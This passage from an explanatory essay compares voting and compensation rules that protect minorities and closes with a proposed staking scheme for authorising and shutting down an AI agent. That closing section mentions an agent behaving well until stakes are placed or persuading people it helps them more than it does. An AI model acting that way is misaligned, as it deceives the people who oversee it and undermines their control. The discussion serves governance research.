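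The veto core can also permit options that hardly anyone accepts, if the opponents disagree about what they would prefer. Dong and colleagues fix this with the approval-weighted veto core, which divides the size of the opposing group by the number of people who accept the option instead of by the total number of voters. If everyone outside a group of 10 in 100 accepts an option, the group can veto 11% of the options instead of 10%. Under the same condition, a group of 40 can veto 67%. More than half the voters can always block an option they find unacceptable.

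They compared these rules with a plain majority threshold, which permits anything that at least half the voters accept.

| Dataset | Elections | Majority threshold permits an option that a minority could block | Disapproval veto core permits an option that most voters reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers to ethical prompts | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 37 | 60 |
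| Self-driving car dilemmas | 60 | 0 | 60 |

In a fifth dataset, which contained 600 simulated elections, the majority threshold failed minorities 115 times. The approval-weighted version never made either mistake because its definition rules both out, so the experiments mainly show how often the simpler rules make them. In the typical political election, the veto core permitted a candidate whom only 4% of voters accepted.

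Voters set their own baselines under these rules by deciding what is acceptable. In the kidney data, though, the researchers inferred acceptability from a model, counting a patient as acceptable to a voter whenever the voter's fitted score for that patient was positive. An AI system that infers approval this way takes the choice of baseline away from the voters.

Whoever writes the list of options can weaken the veto. If someone adds a fifth option that households 4 and 5 like even less than M, they prefer only three of the five options to M, exactly 60%, and can no longer block it. They can still block the added option, so it never passes. Under the approval-weighted version, it takes five such additions to save M, which a system that drafts options automatically could easily produce. Voters can also misreport their preferences by calling every option except their favourite unacceptable,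 though Dong and colleagues assume that they don't.

### Saving votes for what matters

Storable votes let people show how strongly they feel without reporting a number. Each voter gets one vote per decision, plus some bonus votes to use on whichever decisions they like. In the laboratory, this helped minorities win occasionally. In an example from Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, a bloc of 55 citizens wants to pass three proposals and a bloc of 45 wants to stop them.

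| Proposal | Value of winning to each of the 55 | Value of winning to each of the 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

Under majority rule the 55 win everything, for a total welfare of 330. If the 45 won the third vote, the total would be 410. Trading votes can't achieve this, because the majority already wins every vote and has nothing to gain from a trade.

Suppose each citizen has one bonus vote. If the minority puts all its bonus votes on the third proposal, it wins 90 to 55 unless the majority responds. The majority could use its own bonus votes to win 110 to 90, but it doesn't have enough to defend the other proposals too. Its best strategy is to defend the proposals it values most, so the minority has the best chance of winning on those the majority cares little about.

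The ideal strategy is hard to work out, but people don't seem to need it. In an earlier experiment by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, players used more votes when they cared more, and total earnings came close to the theoretical prediction even though nobody followed the theoretical strategy exactly.

In *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008) asked students at Columbia University where they would have used one bonus vote in their student elections, then estimated how those votes would have changed the results. When the minority had especially intense preferences, it would have had a 15% to 30% chance of winning at least one contest, and such wins would have raised total welfare 85% to 95% of the time. When both sides cared equally, the estimated benefit was smaller and less reliable.

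Casella and Sanchez (2022), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, asked 647 Californians about four proposals for the 2016 ballot. Some had one bonus vote, and others used a simple form of quadratic voting, in which each extra vote on the same issue uses up more of a voter's budget. Voters in the quadratic group could cast four ordinary votes on different proposals, three votes worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each, or one worth 2. Neither system changed any of the four results. Casella and Sanchez then drew 10,000 new electorates at random from each sample. The side with fewer voters won at least one proposal in 35% of the electorates with bonus votes and 30% of those with quadratic voting.

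Average welfare was higher under bonus votes and quadratic votes than under majority rule, but the differences were not statistically significant. Both systems give minorities a real chance of winning, but some of those wins lower total welfare. When simulated voters used their votes as the real ones had, total welfare was lower than under majority rule in 28% of the electorates with a minority win under bonus votes and 36% of those with one under quadratic votes. One reason may be that 40% of participants chose the single heavy vote, although theory recommended it for only 24%.

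In the standard version of quadratic voting, casting v votes on an issue costs v² credits. If each vote brings a voter an expected benefit of pu, where u is what the voter has at stake and p is the chance that one vote decides the result, the voter gains most by buying pu/2 votes. Everyone's votes are then proportional to their stakes. *Voting Squared* (2015), by the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl, proposes this as a cure for majority tyranny. Quadratic voting protects a proposal's losers only if they have more at stake in total than the winners, so it would defeat M but pass K over the objections of the four neighbours.

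If people buy votes with money, the surgeon still gets the bus stop, because the surgeon would be willing to buy ten times as many votes as the cleaner and pay a hundred times as much for them. Giving everyone an equal budget of credits removes this advantage. Like dividing points among questions, it shows only which issues matter most to each person.

Quadratic pricing also rewards people who act together. One person with 16 credits can cast 4 votes on an issue, while sixteen people with one credit each can cast 16, so a voter with fake accounts, or friends who will spend credits as a favour, has a large advantage. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, report a similar problem at Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that used a quadratic formula to divide subsidies among projects. Six of the eight organisers they interviewed complained that it favoured the most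 popular projects. Gitcoin has since used a revised formula in 89% of its funding rounds. It gives less weight to support from people who are already connected, and the organisers considered it fairer.

Under all these systems, whoever sets the agenda decides which status quo is at stake in each vote. A hostile majority could put five threatening proposals on one ballot to make a minority divide its votes. *Democracy beyond majoritarianism* describes one remedy, which takes votes only from the winning side and then shares them out equally, so that nobody uses up votes on a proposal and still loses. So far, the evidence for it comes from simulations. Even if the majority doesn't use its own bonus votes, each member of a minority of 10 in 100 needs nine bonus votes to win one decision. Foreigners applying for citizenship can't protect themselves under these systems because they have no votes.

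### Payments that make honesty worthwhile

Where money can change hands, the gainers can pay the losers. But it is hard to find out how much each person would lose, because people who expect compensation have a reason to exaggerate. In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves worked out payments that remove the reason to lie. Everyone reports their gain or loss from each option in money, and the system picks the option with the highest total. Anyone whose report changes which option is picked pays the total amount the others lose from that change.

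Suppose the street is choosing between K and the status quo. Without the business owner, the other four would reject K because they would lose 8 in total, so the owner pays 8 and keeps 12. No single neighbour changes the result, so the neighbours pay nothing. A neighbour who loses 2 could stop K by claiming to lose 15, but the other four would then lose a total of 14, which she would have to pay. If the business were worth only 6 to the owner, he would gain nothing by claiming 20, because he would pay 8 for it. A person's report affects their payment only if it changes the decision, so telling the truth is always best.

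The neighbours are still worse off by 2 each, because the payments reveal their losses but don't compensate them. The baseline is what the others would choose if a person were absent, so the rule gives nobody a right to a quiet street.

The 8 that the owner pays would be just enough to compensate the neighbours, but the system can't divide it according to their reports, because a neighbour who expected to receive whatever she claimed to lose would claim 5. To avoid encouraging false claims, the system can return only money that doesn't depend on the recipient's own report. In 1997 the economist Martin Bailey proposed giving each of n people 1/n of what the system would have collected without that person. Each neighbour would receive 6/5, or 1.2, which cuts her loss to 0.8, and the remaining 3.2 couldn't go to anyone on the street. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont had shown in the 1970s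 that some imbalance is unavoidable, because no system can always choose the option with the highest total, make honest reporting each person's best choice whatever others report, and balance its budget.

The payments also fail when people collude. If two neighbours each claim to lose 20, the group would still reject K with one of those claims removed. Neither neighbour alone changes the result, so together they block K without paying. Because the reports are in money, rich people's preferences also count for more.

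A designer who can make transfers will usually do better by giving up perfect honesty and estimating the losses from outside evidence. The designer can then aim for the highest total gain, subject to nobody losing after the transfers. In the street example, this objective selects K with payments of at least 2 to each neighbour and keeps the full total of 12, while a floor of 0 without transfers gives only 3. Waste reduces the advantage, but K with compensation still beats P if more than 47% of the money reaches the neighbours.

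When the surplus is large, the simplest precaution against underestimating losses is to overpay. If losses might be anywhere between 1 and 3, paying every neighbour 3 covers every loss and still leaves the owner 8 ahead. An independent assessor could hear appeals from people with unusual losses.

People may try to change the baseline used to measure their losses. Someone who hears about a planned road can build a shed in its path and claim compensation, and a business owner could start making noise before a noise rule is written so that quiet looks like a concession. The designer can reduce this by measuring everyone's position at a date before the proposal became public. A court or legislature still has to decide who was entitled to what at that date.

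### Staking resources for and against an AI agent

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose combining several of these ideas to govern a single AI agent, such as one that allocates electricity for a city. People who benefit from the agent stake a special currency on letting it run, and people whom it harms stake the same currency on stopping it. If the stakes on one side are c₁, c₂ and so on, that side's support is

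S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

The agent runs if its support is high enough and exceeds the opposition by a set margin. Its computing budget then grows with the difference between support and opposition, up to a safety limit that more support cannot raise. The chips would enforce the budget, so an agent that lost its authorisation would stop.

The formula favours breadth of support over wealth. In Chandra and colleagues' example, five supporters stake 4 each and one objector stakes 36. Support is 100 and opposition 36, so the agent runs. They assume that people stake roughly what the agent is worth to them. The agent therefore passes a majority vote but fails the compensation test, because the objector loses about 36 while the supporters gain about 20 in total.

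This is weak protection for a small minority. When everyone on a side stakes the same amount, support equals that amount times the square of the number of people. Ten people facing ninety therefore need more than 81 times as much at stake per person to stop the agent, compared with 9 times under the compensation test. Larger minorities do better. On the street, with no margin, the formula rejects K by 32 to 20 and M by 20 to 18, and accepts P. If M gave its gainers 4 each, it would pass by 36 to 20.

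The proposal includes paid compensation, funded by a bond that the company deploying the agent posts. If an investigation confirms harm, the bond goes to the objectors who suffered it. Compensation can't exceed the bond, and the other gainers contribute nothing. People who were harmed but staked nothing against the agent receive nothing, including those who couldn't afford to stake or didn't foresee the harm. When the agent runs despite their objections, the system also spends the objectors' stakes on running and overseeing it.

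The baseline for each person's stake is a world in which the agent doesn't run. The margins shift the effective baseline because an agent that is already running can keep running with less net support than it would need to start. The system's designers set the margins, and outside experts certify the safety limit.

Because the formula uses square roots, people can gain influence by creating fake identities here too. The objector in the example could split the 36 among four accounts and produce an opposition of 144, enough to stop the agent. Chandra and colleagues assume that someone else has verified identities, and they concede that the formula corrects only partly for wealth. They also limit the scheme to agents with a definable community, reversible effects, and harms that an investigator can confirm, which excludes general-purpose chatbots.

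So far the proposal is theoretical, and its main result assumes that everyone knows how much the agent matters to everyone else. Chandra and colleagues consider manipulation by the agent the central open problem. An agent could behave well until people had placed their stakes, or persuade them that it helps them more than it does. Talking five people into staking 4 each would get it the same support as making them better off.
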